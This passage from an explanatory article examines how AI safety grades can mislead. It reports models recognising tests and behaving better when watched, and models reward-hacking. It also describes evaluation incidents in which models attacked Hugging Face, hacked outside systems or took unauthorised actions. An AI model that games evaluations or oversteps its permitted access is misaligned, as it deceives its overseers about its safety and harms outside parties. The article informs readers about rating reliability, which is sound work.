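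Ratings based on tests rely on the assumption that a model behaves much the same way when nobody is testing it, and that assumption is getting weaker. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, found that models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

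If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it could be ranked above a safer model. Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognises 60% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate would be 4% (0.4 × 10%). Model B never recognises a test and misbehaves in 6% of both tests and real tasks. A rater would rank A above B, even though B is safer for customers.

If a system became better at recognising tests, that could also look like a response to the rating. If the next version of A recognised 90% of tests, its measured rate would fall from 4% to 1%, and its developer would appear to have removed most of the problem, but customers would see no improvement. The developer might not have intended this, or even know about it, because training that rewards good test results could also reward recognising tests.

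MIRI's September 2026 review, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. Results are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. IT之家 also mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious kinds of misalignment. If that finding holds, a low rate of reward hacking would be valuable evidence about a model, but only if the model hadn't detected that it was being tested for it.

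Raters can make tests harder to recognise by using realistic tasks and keeping them secret, though secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the rating. They could also compare test results with records of real use. Developers hold most of those records, so raters would need their cooperation.

### Incidents at highly graded companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have the two best grades in the AI Safety Index, but both had serious incidents with AI agents in 2026. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a safety test in July. Anthropic's Claude models began hacking outside systems three times during evaluations, and its Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

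These incidents don't prove that the grades are wrong. The companies with the best grades also run and disclose the most testing, so they have more chances to discover dangerous behaviour and the public is more likely to hear about it. If one developer runs 10,000 tests and 0.03% of them lead to an incident, it will have about three incidents. Another developer that runs 1,000 tests with an incident rate of 0.1% will have only about one, even though its rate is more than three times as high. The second developer might also not disclose its incident.

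Still, the attack on Hugging Face harmed a real company. More testing benefits outsiders only if developers can contain the models they test, and the index doesn't measure containment directly.

Harm in ordinary use is a fairer basis for comparison, though companies with more users will tend to have more of it. xAI's low grade fits its record on such harm, since reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. OpenAI's models were among the strongest on safety benchmarks, but reviewers gave the company only a C for current harms after also considering lawsuits claiming that its chatbot contributed to users' deaths.

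Developers seem to respond more strongly to discovering a serious problem than to getting a poor grade. Anthropic paused its highest-risk training after seeing what some of its training data was teaching its models, which probably cost it more than publishing a whistleblowing policy did. OpenAI's current grade does not reflect the Hugging Face attack because the institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest edition on 3 June 2026, before the attack happened.
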